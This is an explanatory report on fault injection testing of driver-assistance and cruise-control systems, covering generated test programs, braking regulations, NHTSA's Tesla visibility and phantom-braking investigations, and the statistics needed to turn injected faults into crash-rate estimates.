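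For a modular driving system, 96% of the new programs compiled and 93% of those ran to the end, so about 89% were usable. A language model without the extra training reached 55%. The score for how closely the runs matched the hand-built tests, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.45 to 0.89.

The researchers also checked whether the generated tests led to the same conclusions as the hand-built ones. The table shows the share of drives that the modular system completed when the rig dropped some camera frames.

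| Pictures dropped | Following, hand-built | Following, generated | Overtaking, hand-built | Overtaking, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 96.1% | 87.5% | 85.3% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 73.8% | 71.7% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 54.6% | 62.3% |

Following another car tolerates lost pictures much better than overtaking does. That is plausible, because at ten pictures a second, one lost picture makes the distance estimate only 0.1 seconds older, an error of 0.9 m in the running example. But a completed drive may still be unsafe, since a car that followed much too closely without crashing could count as a success. The table also has no row for 0% lost pictures, so it doesn't show how many drives would have failed with no pictures lost.

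The researchers kept a program as a training example only if its fault visibly worsened the driving, and corrections could include requests for a stronger fault. The language model has therefore learned to write tests in which something goes wrong. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but the share that end badly is not a fair estimate of the hazard rate given a fault. The generated tests failed slightly more often in seven of the eight comparisons above, although chance could also explain differences of this size.

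Bit flips did the most damage in the control software, less in the planner and least in the perception network. The researchers say control faults were damaging because they directly affect the car's motion. Later stages can mask errors in perception, as they did in the simulations with corrupted weights.

FaultGene provides little evidence on end-to-end speed control because its end-to-end system, PilotNet, uses front-camera images only to steer, not to set the speed. Only the runs in which the modular system follows another car are directly relevant to cruise control.

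The claimed 72-fold saving applies only to preparing each type of fault, which takes an estimated 12 hours by hand and 10 minutes with the language model. Running the tests on the rig takes just as long either way. For 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs, the researchers estimate that the whole campaign would take 440 hours by hand and 203 with FaultGene, which is 2.2 times as fast. By the same formula, FaultGene would be only 1.1 times as fast for 10,000 runs. These figures leave out the hand-built tests needed for training and the time lost on generated programs that don't run.

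### What the official rules require

Rules for emergency braking matter here because it is often the last automatic protection when cruise control fails. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft that would apply to new car models from November 2027, reproduces UN Regulation 152. According to the regulation's introduction, a failure in the emergency braking system must not endanger the vehicle's safe operation. The regulation defines a self-check as a function that checks for failures continuously, at least while the system is active. It also has an annex on the safety of electronic control systems and an appendix of situations that might trigger a false reaction.

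A draft Indian standard from ARAI, the Automotive Research Association of India, spells out what should follow a failure:

- The system must check itself without appreciable pauses.
- If it finds an electrical failure, the warning light must come on without delay.
- If it has not finished starting up after 15 seconds of driving above 10 km/h, it must inform the driver.

The draft also covers failures that are not electrical, such as a blind or misaligned sensor, but only "upon detection", so the car has to switch on a light only for failures it has detected. A controller that reads 58 m when the car ahead is 20 m away has not detected a failure, so the light stays off. A self-check can easily find an unplugged sensor, but it is much harder for it to find a camera fault that degrades the pictures without stopping them.

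The introduction to Regulation 152 says that weather, among other things, may prevent a system from performing as required. It also says that real conditions should not cause so many false warnings or so much false braking that drivers switch the system off. A manufacturer therefore can't simply make the system brake whenever the camera image is ambiguous.

A newer UN regulation takes a broader approach, but it applies only to systems that do all of the driving, so it doesn't cover a Level 2 cruise control. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies it as Regulation 185. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026)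 reports that the evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real-road trials, and that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

Governments have also worked on a parallel global text. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal that would require manufacturers to describe how a system responds to failures, such as by switching to a fallback, relying on duplicate or dissimilar systems, or withdrawing some automated functions. Manufacturers would also have to document the limitations of their simulators. Describing the intended response would not prove that the car will respond that way, and injecting the failure would be the obvious way to test this.

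### When the camera can't see and the car doesn't notice

The largest current test of these ideas involves cars already on the road that use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance system that controls steering and speed using cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and gave its cars a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and then warn the driver.

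NHTSA is investigating whether that monitor works. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crash reports, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the analysis is the last investigative step before the agency decides what to do.

NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency is also examining six more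 recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting a fatal crash that happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests. Several of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), cover quantities that a fault injection test would measure. For each visibility condition, Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. The agency also wants the monitor's counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms, and the thresholds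 that determine them.

NHTSA has also asked Tesla why it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) already prescribed a constant yellow signal when emergency braking is temporarily unavailable, for example in bad weather. But a driver who loses emergency braking is usually still driving the car, whereas a driver using Tesla's system may be relying on the impaired cameras for both speed and steering. Without a chime, a driver who is looking elsewhere could miss the alert.

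The agency has also asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Radar could have given the car an independent input, but the title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers found. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the 24 requests, including those about this document, the individual crashes and the alerts. By early December 2026 the agency had apparently neither announced a recall nor closed the case.

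### What these crashes add to the fault models

The crashes suggest that glare can keep the driving network from detecting the car ahead and also cause errors in the monitor that should report the problem, because both depend on the cameras. The openpilot simulations did not test this combination. Chen and colleagues corrupted the estimated distance but left the picture clean, so a monitor for glare or fog would have had nothing to detect. To reproduce the combined failure, a tester has to corrupt the picture itself, for example with Possenti and colleagues' fog and glare routines, and run the controller and the monitor on it together.

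The records also contain more evidence of vehicles that the system lost or never detected than of wrong distance estimates. These missed vehicles are more like the missing objects that Bansal et al. and Nascimento et al. injected than like a distance estimate that is 38 m too long. Distance errors aren't necessarily rare, since they may be harder to recognise after a crash and the published summaries don't describe what the network estimated in the seconds before it.

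An injected fault also has a known start, whereas fog thickens gradually and glare can come and go with every bend. Investigators must first decide when visibility became bad enough to count as a fault, and the warning time depends on that decision. A simulation could help by thickening the fog in small steps and recording the densities at which the network stops detecting the car ahead and the monitor reacts. If the network fails first, the range between those two densities is dangerous.

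According to NHTSA's July letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. This is consistent with the driving experiments, in which people often failed to act because they expected the car to handle the situation. Most studies that inject faults into the software do not model this expectation.

### Braking for no visible reason

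Unwanted braking has produced far more reports. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). Owners reported that their cars slowed suddenly on cruise control with nothing ahead. The investigation covered 695,000 cars when the agency closed it on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and about 25,900 reports in all after including Tesla's records and removing duplicates, and the agency identified no crashes.

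Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. If a car doing 70 mph loses 20 mph in one second while another car follows one second behind, and neither driver then changes speed, the cars touch about 4 seconds after the braking starts. That gives an attentive driver time to react. If the second car is only half a second behind, they touch after about 2.2 seconds. The absence of crashes is therefore believable, but it depended partly on how closely other drivers were following.

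In the Tesla complaints to NHTSA, drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars didn't come to a stop. In Paula and colleagues' simulator, only 7 of 32 drivers pressed it. The situations differed in ways that probably matter. The simulated car sounded a collision warning and braked to a standstill, but NHTSA distinguishes the braking in the Tesla complaints from emergency braking, which comes with audible and visual warnings. Drivers may find it easier to recognise false braking when there is no alarm. The drivers who complained are also a self-selected group, and those who did nothing may have been less likely to complain.

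Some of Tesla's data on unwanted braking matched its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates can't be credited with the entire fall, because the number of complaints also rose and fell with news coverage.

A change that stops false braking can make a system slower to brake for real vehicles. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off in poor visibility, including any effect on the number of missed detections. No published evidence shows that the 2022 updates contributed to the later crashes. Even so, after an update that reduces unwanted braking, testers also need to repeat the runs with a missing or distant car ahead.

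### Complaints, findings and recalls

Complaints record what owners believe happened, and they can be a poor indicator of danger. Of the two Tesla investigations, the one into unwanted braking had 1,182 complaints to NHTSA and no crashes. The one into reduced visibility had nine crashes, but NHTSA lists no complaints for it. Drivers feel sudden braking at once, but they may not notice that a monitor has failed to warn them unless they crash.

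A complaint may also give the wrong cause. On 4 December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas for sudden acceleration, which the petitioner had attributed to an electronic flaw. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* quotes the agency's conclusion that driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, was the likely cause. Anyone using those complaints to estimate how often speed controllers accelerate by themselves would probably have counted driver errors as malfunctions.

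An investigation can lack a defect finding for different reasons. NHTSA closed the unwanted-braking case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and stated that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. In the reduced-visibility case, the agency has raised concerns but has not yet determined that there is a defect.

A recall commits the manufacturer to a remedy, but the remedy may not work. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a crash in California in October 2026, nearly three years after a recall of about 2.03 million Teslas. The car drove through a motorway closure and hit a parked police vehicle. The driver reportedly told investigators about being asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but they had not confirmed that the system was active. A single crash can't show whether the recall reduced such collisions.

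### The missing comparison

Investigators of a real crash have no fault-free run for comparison. They can establish that the cameras were impaired and the alert came late, and still not know whether an earlier alert would have saved the driver, or whether the driver would have hit the same car in that glare without assistance.

A large set of ordinary drives could partly replace the missing run. It would have to include times when the cameras were impaired and the monitor gave a timely warning, which leave no crash report. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode. Those figures would allow a comparison of crashes per mile between modes, but not per mile driven in fog or glare, and people may switch the system off when they can't see well.

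The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) examined crash reports that Tesla had submitted late, which the company blamed on a data collection problem that it has since fixed. A letter published by Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data. The most serious crashes would then be the most likely to be missing, which is a serious bias for a study of hazards.

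Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving to a first group of owners on 21 November 2026. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla announces a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and a less strict attention monitor in the faster driving profiles. The notes include no figures for glare, fog or dust, and the nine crashes all happened with earlier versions.

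## From injected faults to the risk of a crash on the road

In a fault injection test, the tester causes the fault and usually chooses when it occurs. This lets the tester rerun the drive without the fault, which investigators of a real crash can't do. But it also means the result doesn't show how often the fault would occur on the road, or how often it would occur at a bad moment, and a crash rate depends on both.

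The expected number of crashes per hour of driving is a sum over all possible faults:

crash rate = Σ λ × d × h × m

- λ is how often the fault occurs per hour
- d is the probability that it meets a dangerous situation, such as a short gap to a slower car, before it ends
- h is the hazard rate given both the fault and the situation
- m is the probability that the interventions fail and the hazard ends in a crash

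A hypothetical fault makes the network overestimate the gap. It occurs 0.0001 times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and d is 0.02, h is 0.8 and m is 0.5. Multiplying the rate by d, h and m gives 8 crashes in 10 million hours. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, this fault would cause about 29 crashes a year.

Fault injection measures only h, the probability that a fault causes an accident if nothing intervenes, and m, the probability that intervention fails to prevent that accident. With Chen and colleagues' distance fault, every run without intervention ended in an accident, so h was in effect 1. The simulated driver prevented 40% of those accidents, so m was 0.6. Neither figure depends on how often the fault occurs.

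A carmaker could estimate d from recorded driving by counting how often its cars come close behind a slower one. d also depends on how long the fault lasts. If such moments arise twice an hour and the fault lasts 36 seconds, d is about 0.02. If a corrupted weight stays in memory for a whole hour's drive, d is about 0.86. Two faults with the same h and m can therefore differ more than 40-fold in risk. λ is harder to estimate because this requires failure statistics for the hardware or logs of errors that the car may never have detected.

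### What a random sample can estimate

Nobody can inject every fault, so even h is usually an estimate from a sample. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, proposed a way to calculate how many random faults a test needs:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, n the number to inject, e the acceptable margin of error and p the expected share of harmful faults. For 95% confidence, t is 1.96. A tester who cannot estimate p uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point, n is then about 9,600 for any very large N, including the 53 billion double bit flips that Zhao and colleagues cite for a production driver assistance system.

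The result is an average, so it gives little information about rare faults. Suppose a million of the 53 billion double flips cause a crash. A sample of 9,600 has an 83% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the tester would correctly report a crash rate of zero, give or take one percentage point, but would have missed every double flip that causes a crash.

An average over a whole network is also a poor guide to its individual layers. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, checked the sample-size formula on a small image classifier. They held each bit of each weight at 0 and then at 1, which made 17.2 million faults and took 37 days, and compared the results with random samples. For 99% confidence and a margin of error of 1 percentage point, the formula gives a sample of 16,625 faults,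 but only 27 of these fall in the first layer. The average margin of error across the layers was 1.57 points. Getting reliable figures for each layer took 307,650 faults.

Random sampling is also inefficient because most of the faults it selects are harmless. *ISimDL* (2023) describes a method that first selects the faults likely to cause errors, and up to 60% of its first hundred or so faults did. As with any worst-case search, that 60% does not measure how often faults in general cause errors. A tester can estimate that frequency by dividing the faults into groups, sampling some groups more heavily, and weighting the results from each group by the group's true size. Cukier, Powell and Arlat studied such estimates for fault-tolerant computers in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (1999).

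Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, recently applied the idea to neural networks. They group the numbers in a layer by how much a bit flip would change them, and inject more faults into groups that are common or hard to predict. The overall failure rate is then

rate = Σ W × r

where W is a group's share of all the numbers and r is the failure rate measured in that group. Suppose 99% of the numbers are in a group where flips cause a failure 0.1% of the time, and 1% are in a group where they do so 60% of the time. The true rate is 0.7%. A tester who injected equally into both groups and forgot the weights would report 30%.

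Bires and colleagues used a classifier small enough to test completely. They needed 34,934 injections instead of 9.4 million and stayed within their one-point margin. The weights were available because the researchers had defined the faults, as single bit flips. They state that they did not assess whether this fault model is realistic. A failure meant only that the classifier changed its answer, which does not show that a car would crash.

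### No hazards in 5,000 runs

When n random runs produce no hazard, the true hazard rate can still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the rate is p, the probability of seeing no hazard is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 5,000 runs the limit is 0.06%, or one hazard in about 1,700 faults.

Jha and colleagues found no hazards in 5,000 random runs, but those runs combined 2,400 bit flips in a graphics chip with runs that overwrote the outputs of software modules. For the bit flips alone, the upper limit on the hazard rate is 0.125%. Only 1.9% of the flips, about 46, changed a command to the car. For flips that change a command, finding no hazards in 46 runs is compatible with a hazard rate of 6%.

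Another 7.35% of the flips crashed or froze the driving software. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle these failures and did not count them as hazards. That assumption may be reasonable for a car designed to drive itself, but in a Level 2 car the backup may be the driver.

A test that finds no hazards can still be useful. Suppose a tester injects 5,000 faults, in the proportions in which they occur on the road and at equally typical moments, and sees no hazard. If faults occur once in 10,000 hours, the crash rate is then at most 6 in 100 million hours. Showing this by driving would take 50 million hours without a crash. The test can replace that driving only if the fault proportions are right.

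### The margin on a prevention rate

The 40% prevention rate for Chen and colleagues' simulated driver comes from 120 runs. Its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 120) = 0.088

or about 9 points, so the true figure for those situations could be anywhere from 31% to 49%. This assumes that the 120 runs were independent. If the ten repeats of each combination were nearly identical, as the fault-free results suggest, there were in effect only 12 runs and the margin is 28 points.

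The same caution applies to the perfect score of the emergency brake with an independent input. With 120 independent runs, the brake might still fail in up to 2.5% of cases, and with 12, in up to 22%. Neither figure accounts for situations that the researchers left out, and repeating the same tests would not change that.

### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

The most common objection to fault injection is that the faults are unrealistic, and there is good evidence that many injected software bugs are. A realistic bug is one that the developers' own tests miss, since developers will have fixed the bugs those tests catch. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, using a tool that imitates common programming mistakes. Up to 72% of the injected bugs were unrepresentative because the systems' regression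 tests, which developers rerun after every change, consistently caught them. A bug's location in the program also affected how representative it was.

By this standard, a bug that adds 38 m to every short distance is unrealistic because the first test drive would expose it, but one that does so only when, say, the car ahead is towing a trailer could reach customers. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* similarly points out that ready-made catalogues of bugs are easy to control and repeat but may lack faults that depend on context.

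Many speed-control studies simulate a bug by overwriting the value it would have produced. In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, Natella, Winter and colleagues (2020) tested how realistic this is. They put more than 10,000 bugs into components of ten ordinary programs and compared the data that each component passed on with the data from a fault-free run. The bugs tended to corrupt a lot of data at once, mostly by a small amount, and often without raising any error. They seldom produced the single flipped bits that many testers inject. If driving software behaves the same way, a bug would be more likely to make the distance, speed and lane position all slightly wrong than to make one of them absurd. None of the ten programs included a neural network, though, so the results are a reason to test driving software with such faults but don't show how cars fail.

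To simulate a network's own mistakes, a tester can copy the errors of a real detector. The simplest model adds random noise to each object's position, with the same spread in every scene. *EMPERROR* (2024) compares this with a model trained on a real detector's errors and finds that the trained model reproduces them more closely. Simple noise can't reproduce errors that depend on other things in the scene, such as reporting the same car twice.

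Errors can also be correlated, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds in a worked example for a camera system's errors in position and speed. Time to collision is calculated from both. In the running example, the false gap of 58 m raises the calculated time to collision from 2.2 to 6.5 seconds. If the network also overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 5 m/s, it rises to almost 15 seconds. Injecting the two errors in separate runs would not produce this value.

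These findings weaken claims about how often an error occurs much more than claims about what it does. A 38 m error leads to the same braking decision whether it is common or rare. But the tester should at least be able to name a way the error could arise.

### One wrong distance and its many causes

Nascimento and colleagues argue for injecting errors into the output of perception, regardless of what causes those errors. Mud on the lens, a damaged weight in the neural network and a software bug can all make a car disappear from the list of detected objects, and the controller responds to that list. One test can therefore represent many causes and work with any make of sensor.

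The argument holds for any component that reads only the corrupted output. It fails for a monitor that also checks the image, because overwriting the output does not corrupt the image. It can also fail over time, because an injected error of 38 m stays constant, whereas the effect of a smear on the lens may change as the car ahead grows larger in the image.

The shortcut also discards the frequency. The rate at which a 58 m reading occurs is

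λ(58 m) = Σ λ(cause) × P(58 m | cause)

and each term needs its own evidence. Corrupting images or weights gives an estimate of P(58 m | cause) for one cause at a time. A sensible programme would use such tests to find out which wrong outputs occur, and the cheaper output tests to find out what they lead to.

### When fog blinds the camera, the monitor and the driver

The chance that two safeguards both fail is the product of their separate failure rates only if they fail independently. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give an approximation for two systems that each fail with a small probability p:

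P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

The correlation ρ is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Suppose the controller's network and the monitor's network each miss a car in one image out of 1,000.

| Correlation | Images in a million that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.6 | about 600 |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation for pairs of networks that classified small pictures of handwritten letters or of animals and vehicles. It was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks had learned from the same pictures, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they had learned from different ones. Giving the networks different designs barely changed the correlation. Special training could remove it, but the networks then made more mistakes.

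These are toy tasks, and the researchers don't apply the figures directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The results still give reason not to treat a second network on the same camera as an independent check. By the researchers' calculation, proving that a correlation is low enough also takes about as much data as proving safety directly.

A single cause can also impair several sensors at once. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, recorded a test vehicle with radar, lidar and a camera in artificial rain and fog, by day and by night, and warn that bad weather can degrade all three. Radar is usually affected least. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the emergency brake's independent input was always correct, so the brake's perfect score doesn't show how it would perform in weather that impairs both the camera and the brake's sensor.

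In the invented example, suppose half of all faults occur in fog, where close calls are three times as likely and the interventions nearly always fail.

| | λ | d | h | m | Crashes in 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Fog | 0.00005 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 22.8 |
| Total | 0.0001 | | | | 26.8 |

A tester who measured d, h and m only in clear weather would expect 8 crashes, less than a third of the true number. The error grows if the monitor improves only in clear weather. If m fell to 0.01 in clear weather but stayed the same in fog, the tester would underestimate the crash rate by a factor of more than 140.

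This is probably the most serious objection to the openpilot results, because the Tesla crashes in poor visibility seem to follow the same pattern. Corrupting the camera picture is only part of the remedy, since fog can impair other sensors too. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit also has 27 routines for lidar and 26 for radar, so a tester can degrade several sensors over the same stretch of a recording. They also treat interacting faults as a separate category. The tester would still need a simulated driver who sees less in fog, which the openpilot simulations lack.

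### How far to trust the simulator

Any decent simulator can correctly calculate how far a car travels while braking at 5 m/s², because the physics is simple. Simulators are much less reliable for testing what a network outputs, because the network receives a rendered image instead of a real one. Overwriting the distance partly avoids this problem, since it replaces the number that the image would have affected most. But some findings still depend on the image, including openpilot's loss of the car ahead at 2 m.

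A simulator also can't show accidents with things it leaves out. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues put a vehicle behind the test car, so their simulations couldn't show it being hit from behind.

The direction of the error is usually unknown. Simulated brakes that respond too quickly make m look too low, while a simulated driver who never changes lane makes it look too high. Researchers can check the simulation by repeating some fault-free drives on a test track and comparing following distances and braking, then doing the same with a few mild faults and a soft target. Chen and colleagues list tests in actual vehicles as future work. Until someone runs them, a prevention rate measured in a simulator is a prediction of the rate in a real car.

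Simulation errors usually distort comparisons less than absolute figures. If the simulated road has too much grip, two emergency braking systems will both look better than they are, but the better one will probably still perform better. This may not hold if the two systems depend on different parts of the simulation, for example if one uses simulated camera images and the other uses exact distances.

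### Why each faulty run needs a fault-free twin

Some crashes during an injection would have happened without the fault, as openpilot's fault-free runs in the sudden-stop situation showed. A tester who attributes every crash to the fault therefore overestimates how many it caused.

The best comparison is between two runs with the same road, traffic and starting conditions that are identical until the fault is injected. Suppose a tester runs 120 such pairs, and 60 of the faulty runs and 40 of the fault-free runs end in a crash. Both runs crash in 38 pairs, only the faulty run crashes in 22, and only the fault-free run crashes in 2, perhaps because the fault made the car in the faulty run slow down early. The fault raised the crash rate by (22 − 2) / 120, or about 17 percentage points.

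Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If the tester treated the runs as two separate groups, the margin of error would be about 12 points. With pairing it is about 7, because the 38 situations that were fatal even without the fault no longer add noise.

Some simulators don't repeat a drive exactly, even with the same settings, so the tester has to run the fault-free drive many times to learn how much it varies. Jha and colleagues ran each fault-free drive 50 times. They then counted how often a faulty car came closer to an obstacle, or strayed further from the middle of its lane, than in any of those 50 runs. For throttle faults in Baidu's Apollo, the figure was 7%. But even with a harmless fault, the car would go beyond the fault-free runs on one of these two measures by chance in up to 4% of runs, so much of the 7% may be due to chance.

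Comparing unpaired groups of drives can hide a cause other than the injected faults. In Nascimento and colleagues' junction experiment, the injection software itself may have shortened the passing distances. Running the same drives with the software on but set to inject nothing would have shown whether it did.

### Claims that hold up and claims that don't

Fault injection provides its strongest evidence when it produces a counterexample. If a carmaker claims that emergency braking will catch any error in the estimated distance, one run in which it doesn't refutes the claim. The same run must be safe without the fault, and the error must be physically possible, but it doesn't matter how often the error occurs. If the run was simulated, the carmaker can still dispute the simulator's accuracy, and repeating the run once on a test track would settle the matter.

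Comparing two monitors under the same fault is nearly as strong, because λ, d and h are the same for both and cancel out:

crash rate with A / crash rate with B = m(A) / m(B)

Chen and colleagues' emergency brake prevented 100% of accidents after distance faults when it had an independent input, and 19% when it had a shared one. Even if the 120 runs carried only as much information as 12 statistically independent runs, the brake would have succeeded in about 12 with the independent input and 2 with the shared one. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

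The cancellation works for one fault at a time. After mixed faults, the simulated driver alone did better than the full set of driver, command check and independent-input brake (69% to 52%), but after distance faults the full set did better (100% to 40%). If these were the only two faults and were equally dangerous without safeguards, the full set would be safer overall as long as distance faults made up more than about 23% of the total. Nobody knows the real share, so a ranking across several faults is reliable only when one design does best on all of them.

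A crash rate is a much weaker claim, because it depends on λ and d. If the fault rate is known only to be between once in 1,000 hours and once in 10 million hours, the crash rate is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, however carefully the tester measured h and m.

Injection can't prove that a car is safe either, since a test covers only the faults on its list. Ordinary driving isn't limited to a list, but proving safety that way takes enormous distances. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that human drivers in Germany travel at least 250 million km for each death they cause. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car is at least that safe takes 750 million km without a death. A thousand test cars covering 20,000 km a year each would need more than 37 years. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have a 5% chance of passing this test, and one ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter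 of the time. Each new release of the driving network could change the death rate, so the count would have to start again.
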